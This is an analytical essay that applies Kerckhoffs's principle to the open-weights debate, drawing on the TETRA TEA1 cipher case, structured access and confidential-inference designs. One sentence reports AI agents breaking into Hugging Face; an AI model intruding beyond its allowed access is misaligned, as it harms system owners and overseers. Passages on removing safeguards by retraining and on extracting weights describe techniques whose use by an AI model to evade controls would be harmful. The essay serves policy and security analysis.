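# Is withholding model weights security through obscurity? Kerckhoffs's principle in the open-weights debate

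## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and why do cryptographers distrust secret designs?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret from people who intercept them. It requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the correspondents share and can replace. Engineers also apply the rule beyond ciphers to condemn "security through obscurity", which means relying on the secrecy of how a system works as its main protection. Some people who want AI companies to publish their models' weights argue that keeping weights secret is the same mistake. Their opponents consider it ordinary access control, which means deciding who may use or hold something and enforcing that decision.

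A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind today's chatbots, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture fixes the order of those operations, and the weights are the values the model multiplies by. Training starts with values that produce nonsense and adjusts them in small steps until the output is useful. The weights and architecture are enough to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer or its hosts, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to a service. Much of the dispute is over whether weights resemble a cipher's design or its key, so it matters exactly what Kerckhoffs's principle covers.

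### Three statements of the principle

The rule takes its name from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, a two-part article of 1883 for a French military journal, complained that the army's ciphers were weak and explained what a good one would need. A few people who exchange letters for a short while can get by with all sorts of ingenious tricks, he wrote, since they can change their arrangements when they like. Army commanders are in another position. They need a method that will serve indefinitely, and they must never carry an object or paper that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For them he set six requirements:

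1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without harm.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change or modify it whenever they wish.
4. It must suit the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
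6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long series of rules to observe.

Kerckhoffs's principle, as people now call it, is his requirement that the system should not need secrecy. He applied it to the material part of the system (tables, dictionaries, mechanical devices), not the key. His main target was the code dictionary that the French army then used, a book for turning words and phrases into groups of numbers. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had improved the grille, a metal plate with windows through which the sender writes the letters of a message. Kerckhoffs thought the improved version looked undecipherable but judged it unfit for war because it depended entirely on secrecy. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

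People often miss that a designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep the design secret. The principle only requires the designer to assume that the enemy will get hold of it. Kerckhoffs went further when he advised teaching the method openly.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, formalized the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations. The key *i* selects one of them, which turns a message *M* into the cryptogram *E = TᵢM*. A receiver who knows *i* applies the inverse transformation to recover *M*. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and the probability of each key, but not *i*.

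Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He answered that his definition already allows for this, because if the enemy is unsure which of several cipher types is in use, the choice of type counts as part of the key. This may add little security. An enemy who must also guess among eight known types has eight times as many possibilities to consider, which is the same as making the key three bits longer, a slight gain for an 80-bit key. Shannon also argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. He applied this even to an entirely new cipher to which the enemy could at first assign no probability.

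Under Shannon's definition, a design with no key has no secrecy. It consists of a single transformation, and anyone who knows that transformation can reverse it, so a codebreaker who knows the design has the same information as the intended reader.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper lists eight principles for the mechanisms that control who can read or change stored information. One of them, open design, is that "the design should not be secret." Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a mechanism, and not on attackers' ignorance. "Decoupling" the mechanism from the keys makes it possible to show the mechanism to anybody. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design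 that breaks one calls for a careful review, which may show that the trouble is unimportant.

### Why put the secret in the key

A cipher's key is small, and the radio cipher discussed below uses 80-bit keys, about as much data as a ten-letter word. The design, however, has to reach everyone who builds or repairs the equipment, and every machine contains some form of it. Kerckhoffs's argument did not depend on clerks being disloyal. He wrote that if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement in which one of them takes part may give it away. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it "simply not realistic" to keep any widely distributed system secret.

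A leaked key is also easy to replace, at least in principle. The correspondents agree on a new key and keep using the same equipment. If the design leaks, they need a new design, new machines or software for every user, and time to test it all. In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) concludes from Kerckhoffs's demands about secrecy and keys that any secret is a point where a security system may break, so a system should have few secrets, and its owners should be able to replace them easily.

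Kerckhoffs was less confident in replacing keys than later summaries of his rule suggest. He thought the ability to change keys was essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the countless incidents of a long campaign. Some officers had argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date and an army can always change its key. He replied that once the enemy has solved one dispatch, it can immediately read every further dispatch under the same key, and that a large army will go on sending such dispatches for some time. Replacing a secret helps only if its owner notices the loss and can get the replacement to everyone who needs it.

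Because the design contains no secret, any number of people can share it. Each group chooses its own key, and a group that loses its key exposes only its own traffic. The US government standardised the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose workings are public. Public ciphers of this kind now protect government and critical infrastructure networks, according to *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain*, a report in the trade publication Critical Comms. But when all users share one secret, carelessness by any of them harms the rest. Kerckhoffs saw this problem in the army of his day, where the need for secrecy more or less limited enciphered correspondence to the commanders-in-chief, although their subordinates needed it too.

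Cryptographers now stress above all that a public design gets examined. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if the mechanism holds no secrets, many reviewers can study it without worrying that their review will weaken it, and a sceptical user can check the system before trusting it. Kerckhoffs gave an example of what can happen without such scrutiny. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the text in a few hours. Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors recommended ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve within the hour, and he attributed their confidence partly to the lack of serious published work on codebreaking.

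This last argument is weaker than the others in one respect, because publishing a design lets outsiders study it but does not ensure that anyone will. A public design that nobody has examined may be as bad as a secret one.

### Obscurity alone, and obscurity as an extra layer

The phrase "security through obscurity" covers two practices that should be judged differently. The first is relying entirely, or almost entirely, on a secret design, so that the system is secure only while the enemy does not know how it works. This violates Kerckhoffs's principle. The second is building a system that would stay secure if its design were disclosed, then keeping the details secret anyway as a further obstacle to attackers. If the key would still protect the messages after the enemy learned the complete design, the obscurity is an extra layer.

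Many security engineers accept secrecy as an extra layer of defense. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance. Some of them would still keep its design secret, because this may make a break-in significantly harder and especially more likely to be detected. An attacker who has to probe an unknown system makes mistakes that attract attention.

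Secrecy can add a layer of protection, but it also keeps honest reviewers from examining the design. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how well the designers review their own work and how long the secret would last. People may also be tempted to rely on the secrecy. Buyers can't tell whether a cipher with a secret design is strong or weak, so they have to take the maker's word for it.

### TEA1, a secret cipher in police radios

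Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) is a European radio standard. Police forces, emergency services, armed forces, and operators of pipelines, ports and electricity grids use it in many countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the specification but kept the ciphers secret. Approved manufacturers could obtain the ciphers only under a non-disclosure agreement, which required them to build defences against reverse engineering into their products.

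Engineers at Philips Crypto in Eindhoven developed one of these ciphers, TEA1, in 1996 and 1997 as consultants to ETSI, according to the entry *TEA1* in Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment. Members of ETSI's expert group evaluated the cipher, but no outside cryptographer reviewed it. ETSI meant it for general and commercial use. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that TEA1's customers were mainly critical infrastructure operators around the world, along with some police and military agencies outside Europe.

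Like the other ciphers in its family, TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but a hidden preliminary step inside the cipher reduces it to 32 bits. An eavesdropper therefore has to try at most 2³² keys, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2⁸⁰, which is some 281 trillion times as many. Crypto Museum reports that recovering a TEA1 key took about one minute on a commercial laptop, after which all past and future traffic under that key was readable. At the same pace, trying every 80-bit key would take roughly 535 million years. According to Crypto Museum, the researchers who found the weakness later broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998 as well.

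Those researchers worked at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how they recovered the secret ciphers by reverse engineering an off-the-shelf Motorola radio. They bought a TETRA radio on eBay, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*. They made the weakness public in July 2023, about 26 years after Philips designed the cipher.

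During that time the shortened key was hidden from only some people. Cees Jansen, one of the developers, told Crypto Museum that the reduction was required for export approval and was clearly visible in the code. Anyone with the official specification could have seen it. Meijer and colleagues think that hostile parties, including states, probably had the specification too, through theft or reverse engineering, while the companies that installed the radios and the people who used them knew nothing. The non-disclosure rules also restricted academics, who obey such agreements, more than spies. Secrecy seems to have deterred even research that the rules did not prevent. One of the most severe of the five vulnerabilities in the paper did not require the secret ciphers, and the researchers suspect that the closed nature of the system had discouraged people from looking.

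In a statement of 24 July 2023, ETSI (2023) acknowledged weaknesses in TEA1 but rejected the word "backdoor", arguing that export control regulations determine the strength of the encryption. Whatever the motive for the short key, the buyers could not see that it was short, and any competent reader of a published cipher would have noticed.

TEA1 does not prove that secret ciphers are bad, because a 32-bit key would be just as weak in a published design. ETSI noted that the researchers had found no weakness in TEA2 and TEA3, sister ciphers it had also kept secret. For those two, secrecy does appear to have been an extra layer, and losing it has not exposed their traffic. Meijer and colleagues likewise allow that a system can survive the loss of secrecy if nobody relied on it. In TEA1's case, secrecy stopped customers from finding out which of several outwardly similar products was the weak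 one.

ETSI then changed its policy. *ETSI Releases TETRA Algorithms to the Public Domain* (The Critical Communications Review, 2023) reports that ETSI's technical committee for TETRA met in October 2023 and reached full consensus on publication. The decision, which ETSI (2023) announced on 14 November, covered all seven encryption algorithms, including three added only in 2022, and both sets of authentication algorithms. ETSI's reasoning resembled Saltzer and Schroeder's. It explained that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and repair flaws before the algorithms go into wide use.

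Outside cryptanalysts have since studied the ciphers. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) reports that the 80-bit register that processes the key in TEA3 unexpectedly splits into two 40-bit registers, but it describes no practical attack on the cipher. The paper also mentions in passing that TEA7, one of the three ciphers from 2022, is obviously weakened, as TEA1 was, though this time customers can read about the weakness.

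## How does each side of the open-weights debate use the principle?

ETSI published the TETRA ciphers expecting outsiders to find flaws in time for someone to repair them. On 24 July 2026 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft used the same argument about AI models in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. A week before the letter, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best products of OpenAI and Anthropic. The release rattled investors, and policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

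Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. Neither text mentions Kerckhoffs. The letter refers to obscurity once and Amodei's reply never does, so testing the two positions against the principle first requires spelling out what each one assumes.

### The case for openness

Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access to AI, more competition, and customers who are not locked into one supplier. In its two-paragraph security argument, the signatories first conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability.

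The signatories then argued that attackers can breach closed models, customers can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine how a model behaves, look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories wrote that open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity."

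Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the open-source software company Red Hat, was blunter when he explained in 2026 why his company had signed, citing an old principle of information technology that "security through obscurity is less secure." His main evidence is Linux, the open-source operating system. Open-source software now underlies most large companies' systems, though sceptics once claimed that only closed development could produce software reliable enough for them. Wright also stressed that an AI product includes, besides the model, the software that gives the model its tasks, isolates it from other systems and limits what it can do. That software is ordinary code, so the comparison with Linux fits it well. The comparison fits weights less easily, because a programmer can spot mistakes by reading source code, whereas researchers learn about weights mostly by running the model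 and experimenting on it.

The argument is several years older than the letter. In 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It eventually gathered 1,821 signatures, including that of Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer whose blog covered the TETRA weakness. The signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it naive at best to think that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. A person could agree that it isn't the only way and still want some models kept closed.

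Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar but limited argument in a 2024 essay. In the passage that Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes, he was discussing unintentional harm, which he thought covered most of people's worries about AI. He wrote that open-source AI should be much safer in this respect because the systems are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them. He treated deliberate harm separately. This distinction hardly arises for a cipher, because its designers and honest users want it to resist the same enemy, but a language model may work exactly as designed and still help a malicious user.

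Zuckerberg later became more cautious about release. Nolan (2025) reported this in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, after Zuckerberg had written about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August 2026 he defended openness again in an essay, which Chan and Ortutay (2026) describe in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. By their account, his chief concern was now that a few companies or governments might control advanced AI. This argument about power would hold even if secret weights were perfectly secure.

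### Two claims about secrecy

People who criticize closed models as security through obscurity may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that withholding weights is bad security, so a developer who relies on their secrecy is making the mistake Kerckhoffs warned armies about. The weak claim is that keeping weights secret gives up the benefit of outside scrutiny, which could be true even if nobody ever steals them.

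Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security* (2024) states the strong claim plainly. It responded to a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that recommended monitoring open-weight models for risks without restricting them. The article praised the agency for avoiding "security through obscurity" and argued that nobody can rely on hiding generative AI as a defence, because bad actors will find what is hidden, on purpose or by accident.

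Its examples do not all support that conclusion. One is a developer who accidentally publishes login credentials. Kerckhoffs's principle allows credentials to be secret, so this example shows only that people can be careless with keys. Another is a server whose owner has moved it to an unusual network port in the hope that attackers will not look there, which is security through obscurity. The strong claim depends on which example is closer to a file of weights.

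Alec Muffett, a veteran of the Unix era, drew a similar conclusion from the history of Unix in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*. In the 1980s AT&T owned Unix and let universities have the source code only under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored by passing copies around. By about 1995 Linux had become a credible replacement that anyone could use, and within another decade or so most commercial versions of Unix had died out. Muffett expects the same to happen with AI weights. He noted that less than two years passed between the first public leak of a large company's proprietary model and hobbyists running models with 671 billion parameters (weights) on $1,500 computers.

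Muffett called a published list of the usual precautions for protecting files great security policy, and said he would treat a company's strategy papers or personnel database that way. But he argues that guarding weights won't preserve a technological lead, because rivals will catch up by other routes. A developer who wants to delay a dangerous capability by a year might accept his whole historical account and still lock up the weights.

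The July letter makes the weak claim but not the strong one. It says that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe" and that openness "may be" an important path to safety. The signatories fit this reading. Google and OpenAI, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* calls Anthropic's two biggest closed-model rivals, signed after first abstaining. They evidently do not think that every company that keeps its weights secret is making an elementary mistake.

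The argument for the strong claim has three premises once its unstated steps are filled in. The letter O marks the premises of the case for openness.

- O1. A system that is secure only while its workings stay secret has poor protection, because such secrets get out and are hard to replace.
- O2. A model's weights are part of its workings, as a cipher's design is.
- O3. Developers of closed-weight models rely mainly on the secrecy of the weights to prevent harm.

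If all three are true, closed-weight models have poor protection. The weak claim needs only two premises:

- O4. Outsiders find flaws that a developer's own staff miss.
- O5. Outsiders can examine a model properly only if they hold its weights.

From these it follows that withholding weights leaves some flaws undiscovered. It does not yet follow that anyone should publish weights. For that, advocates of openness need two more premises, and the comparison with open-source software tends to carry them in unannounced:

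- O6. When outsiders find a flaw in an open-weight model, someone can repair it, and the repair reaches the people at risk.
- O7. The good that examiners and defenders do with published weights outweighs the harm that attackers do with them.

### A formal argument for scrutiny

Security engineers have mostly defended the weak claim from experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) try to prove a version of it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They say that software vendors have business reasons to promote obscurity, such as protecting intellectual property, and that AI companies have recently used similar arguments to justify keeping models secret.

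In their model, hackers choose which system to search for vulnerabilities. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit it or sell it. Examining a system has a cost only if the system is closed. Each hacker's chance of finding the flaw first is their share of the total weighted skill of everyone searching the same system. Bad hackers usually gain more from success, because an exploitable flaw can be worth far more than the reputation or reward earned by reporting it.

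Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a flaw is worth 1 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one, that the two are equally skilled, and that examining the closed system costs 2. The good hacker would lose money on the closed system even by finding the flaw first, and so searches the open one. Competing there would give the bad hacker an even chance at 10, which is worth 5, while searching the closed system alone is worth 10 minus 2, or 8. The bad hacker therefore searches the closed system and finds its flaw, while the good hacker finds and reports the flaw in the open one. Park and Park prove that the same pattern holds for many hackers and many systems, under conditions they consider realistic. In equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by choosing differently, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

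In the model, openness helps because a good hacker's report leads to a repair (premise O6). An AI operator can repair a service on its own servers but, by the letter's own admission, has no control over copies of weights that people have already downloaded. The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost, and the authors acknowledge that the result does not automatically extend to cases where everyone faces a small cost. Running a large model takes expensive hardware even if the weights are free.

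Park and Park define openness to include documentation, promises not to sue honest researchers, and payments for reported flaws, as well as publication. A company could do the first three without publishing its weights. Their result is therefore evidence that developers should make their models easy to examine, and it supports publishing weights only to the extent that O5 is true.

### The case for withholding

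Amodei's reply, published by Anthropic as *Our position on open-weights models*, is more limited than some of his critics suggested. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, and that the most dangerous one might be a model that a state trains in secret for its army and security services.

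His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of this risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor how people use them, and because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has released.

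He proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, but did not conclude that developers should withhold all weights. He thought the tests should show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and he mentioned research that might make open-weight models safer. He agreed with the letter on competition and on customers' control over their own systems. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, which is the dispute behind O7.

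Amodei's reasons cover the risks of release but not how a developer should run a model it has kept. Four years earlier, Toby Shevlane (2022), then at the University of Oxford, had argued in *Structured Access* that developers should let people use a model without giving them the means to rebuild or alter it. He used OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that customers reached over the internet, as an early example. OpenAI sorted uses into those it allowed, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could watch for violations and block the people responsible.

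Shevlane's argument rests on the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can copy the weights and pass them on, and they can use the model to write essays or classify posts. Publishing the weights gives away both the information and the tool, while a service can offer the tool and keep the information. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version.

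He also explains why developers cannot achieve the same result by publishing everything except some sensitive part. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute online, and then they had full use of it. Shevlane considers this no solution. The episode is a fair example of security through obscurity in AI, because the only barrier was users' ignorance of code that others could easily supply. The best-known advocate of structured access thus rejects the practice that the openness side accuses his camp of.

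Shevlane's proposal differs from plain secrecy in two further ways. First, a developer can revoke access or withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe, whereas nobody can take back information once it is out. Second, Shevlane insists that structured access does not mean a lack of transparency. Outside researchers could, for example, send the developer a tool for analysing a model's internal workings, and the developer would run it on the weights and return the results. It is fair to ask whether developers do enough of this, but he has at least described how it could work.

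### Do its defenders compare weights to a private key?

A natural way to reconcile withholding with Kerckhoffs's principle is to treat the weights as the key. The developer could then publish the model's architecture, as a cipher designer publishes an algorithm, and keep only the weights secret. On this view, the principle would be a reason to guard the weights.

Neither Amodei nor Shevlane makes this comparison. It is a reconstruction of their view, meant to answer the charge of obscurity in the accuser's own terms. Shevlane's nearest image is a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, where the card is the user's permission and the model's capabilities are behind the doors. The literal secret keys in his chapter belong to techniques for encrypting weights so that the model performs well only for someone who supplies the key. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University,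 similarly writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that the mechanisms that make models refuse requests are not foolproof, but that leaving a pistol on the table is different from locking it in a cabinet. Both images describe access control, and their plausibility depends on how good the lock is and what people can obtain elsewhere.

The case for withholding therefore doesn't need the comparison to a key, and the premises below don't include it. They are labeled W to show that they belong to this side.

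- W1. Some models can, or soon will, give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks.
- W2. A developer that keeps the weights can decide who uses the model and for what, watch for misuse, and cut users off.
- W3. People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards without the developer's knowledge.
- W4. A developer cannot take back weights it has published.
- W5. Withholding keeps the capability from likely attackers for long enough to matter, because they can neither steal the weights nor quickly get an equivalent model.
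- W6. Outsiders can examine a model well enough without holding its weights.

Together these premises support withholding the weights of models dangerous enough to satisfy W1, but give no reason to withhold the rest. Amodei accepts a weaker form of W3, since he calls guardrails on open weights very difficult, not impossible. His reply supports W5 the least. He writes that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

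The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies. The letter's signatories concede W4 outright. The sharpest conflict is between O5 and W6, which are opposing positions on whether examiners need the weights themselves. O3 and W2 also conflict, because the charge of obscurity assumes that secrecy provides most of the protection, while defenders of withholding say that a provider's control over its service does.

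### Who gains from each argument

Both sides have money at stake. Shepard pointed out that open-weight models could spread AI use around the world and so increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits if many firms train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face, another signatory, runs a platform where people share models and data. Academics like Artzi depend on open models for research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, though he writes as a professor.

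On the other side, open models threaten the valuations of companies that sell access to closed ones. Axios reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but denied that this was his goal. Shevlane had already admitted that commercial motives played a part in OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 only as a service. He also raised the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

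Positions on distillation also match commercial interests. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique, although its signatories accept legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models. Zuckerberg also defended it, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Anthropic, whose models others have reason to copy, wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

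Such interests are a reason to check the premises carefully, but they are little guide to which premises are true. They do explain some of the loose use of evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Red Hat presents this as proof that openness aids security. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues more narrowly that customers who have a model's weights can decide for themselves how to use it, instead of being bound by a hosting provider's rules. The episode is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no provider can restrict, but it does little to support O4 because no outside examiners discovered a hidden flaw.

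### What security's experience carries over

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) take a position between the two camps in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, published at AAAI. Sunoo Park later worked on the game-theoretic model. They ask what people who work on AI can learn from the security community's long experience with transparency. They draw three themes from that experience, covering the benefits of transparency and how security researchers weigh it against competing interests, and look for a parallel to each in AI. A case study traces how transparency shaped research on anonymization, the removal of identities from data about people.

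Hall, Mundahl and Park think the old lesson is relevant because the idea that hiding a system's workings protects it keeps coming up in discussions of AI transparency, and security researchers know its pitfalls well. But they do not think the lesson requires developers to disclose every detail. Security researchers balance openness against its side effects, so an appeal to their experience cannot by itself show that a developer must publish its weights.

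They also point out that modern AI systems raise transparency issues that other security-critical systems do not. One difference is how they can be misused. People who attacked TEA1, a cipher used in TETRA radios, wanted to defeat it, and a stronger cipher would have stopped them. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack needs the model to work well, so outsiders who improve its abilities may make it more useful for that purpose. Scrutiny could still help by exposing weak safeguards, provided that the developer can strengthen them afterwards. The developer usually can if the model runs on its own servers. For published weights, that depends on whether a safeguard can keep working when users are free to retrain the model.

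## Are weights the design, the key, or the thing the key protects?

The charge of obscurity rests on premise O2, that weights are part of how a model works, just as the design is part of how a cipher works. But a cipher involves a key and a message as well as a design, and weights might correspond to any of the three. Kerckhoffs objected only to relying on the secrecy of the design, and he took for granted that the message was worth hiding. Withholding weights is therefore a mistake if they are the design, ordinary practice if they are the key, and the purpose of the system if they are the message.

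### Weights as the design

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes releasing models in tiers, describes weights as capturing what a model has learned. Two models with the same architecture but different weights may behave nothing alike. Anyone who wants to know why a model refuses one request and grants another has to study the weights, much as a reviewer of a cipher studies its specification. Weights also somewhat resemble Kerckhoffs's main target, the French army's code dictionary, a large table that the system could not work without.

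Unlike a cipher's specification, however, a model's weights explain very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the code and the training data. Someone who has only the weights has a working model but no account of how its developer made it.

The larger difficulty is that publishing weights gives away more than publishing a cipher does. An enemy who reads the public standard for AES can encrypt his own messages, but he still can't read anyone else's without their keys. Anyone who obtains published weights gets the model's full abilities, and the developer has no further secret to prevent their use. Kerckhoffs could recommend teaching a cipher in military schools only because the key would still protect the dispatches.

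Kerckhoffs's cure for a secret design was to move the secret into a key. A developer who accepted that weights are like a design would therefore look for a way to publish them and protect the dangerous abilities with a short key. Some researchers are trying to do this. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes "model usage control", in which the owner finds a small set of weights to which the model is very sensitive and replaces their values, which makes the model useless. The original values are the key, and a user who has them can restore the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) aims to lock only some capabilities, so that everyone can use the public ones and a small key unlocks the private ones. It criticises methods that withhold whole add-on modules, partly because keeping some parameters back undermines the point of an open release.

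These proposals follow Kerckhoffs closely, but their protection is limited. Under model usage control, a user who applies the key recovers the complete original weights and can then copy them without the key. The protection also has to withstand people who lack the key but can retrain the published model.

### Weights as the key

Shannon's definition of a cipher gives some mathematical support for comparing weights to a key. In that definition, the key *i* selects one transformation, *Tᵢ*, from a family. A neural network's weights, *θ*, similarly select one function, *f_θ*, from the family that its architecture defines.

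*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses the resemblance between weights and keys to study how much a model's answers reveal about its weights. In a chosen-plaintext attack, a codebreaker obtains the encryptions of messages they choose and tries to work out the key. Recovering a network's weights from its answers to chosen inputs is a similar problem, with the network as an unusual encryption algorithm. But the paper notes that nobody designs neural networks to resist such attacks. A modern cipher's designer tries to ensure that even a huge number of chosen messages will reveal nothing useful about the key, whereas a model's developer trains it to give informative answers to inputs that customers choose.

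A key also has no value apart from what it opens. Someone who steals the key to a police radio network still has to intercept the traffic, but a model's weights are themselves what the thief wants, and he needs only the hardware to run them. Almost any random number of the right length works equally well as a cipher key, whereas random weights produce nonsense. Training useful weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *SLIP*, a Microsoft paper on protecting models (Refael, Hakim et al., 2024). Weights are also much larger than a key and hard to replace once they leak.

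The model-protection design described below encrypts both the weights and the architecture. That makes sense if both are contents worth protecting, but developers who thought of the weights as a key would have little reason to hide the architecture.

### Weights as the message

In 2024 OpenAI proposed six measures for securing AI infrastructure. It wrote that developers may want to protect weights because they "embody the power and potential" of the algorithms, data and computing that went into them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. One of the measures was to keep weights encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models. This treats weights as the thing the key protects, like a military dispatch, and keeping a dispatch secret is not security through obscurity.

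Encrypting stored weights is simple, but protecting them while the model runs is harder because the chip has to multiply by the actual numbers. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are still too slow for large models, so engineers try to keep the weights readable in as small a part of the machine as possible, an approach called confidential computing. It relies on processors that can set aside an enclave, or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

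Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security firm and an AI developer, gives a reference design. It works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the model with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key-management service. The encrypted model can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The company that owns the machine, often a cloud provider, starts a small loading program inside an enclave.
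3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. This signed statement, the attestation, also contains a new public key, with which anyone can encrypt something that only the enclave can read.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key-management service, which checks the signature and whether the owner has approved software with that fingerprint.
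5. If the checks succeed, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

In this scheme, Kerckhoffs's key is the data key together with the second key that protects it, his "system" is the loading program and the procedure around it, and the weights are the message. The white paper calls for all the parties to be able to audit the program's source code, and warns against putting any of the owner's secrets in it, since people could find them by reverse engineering. It assumes that the attacker controls the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret with a system that follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which is the best answer to the strong claim that secret weights are bad security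 in themselves.

With this scheme, unlike a cipher, nobody needs to know the data key, because the service releases it to whatever software its policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that decrypting the model requires authorisation rather than knowledge of a key. Anyone who takes over an account that can edit the policy can get the weights without learning the key. They also warn that a thief might store the encrypted weights for years in the hope that a key will leak or codebreaking will improve. Changing the key afterwards would not protect the stolen copy.

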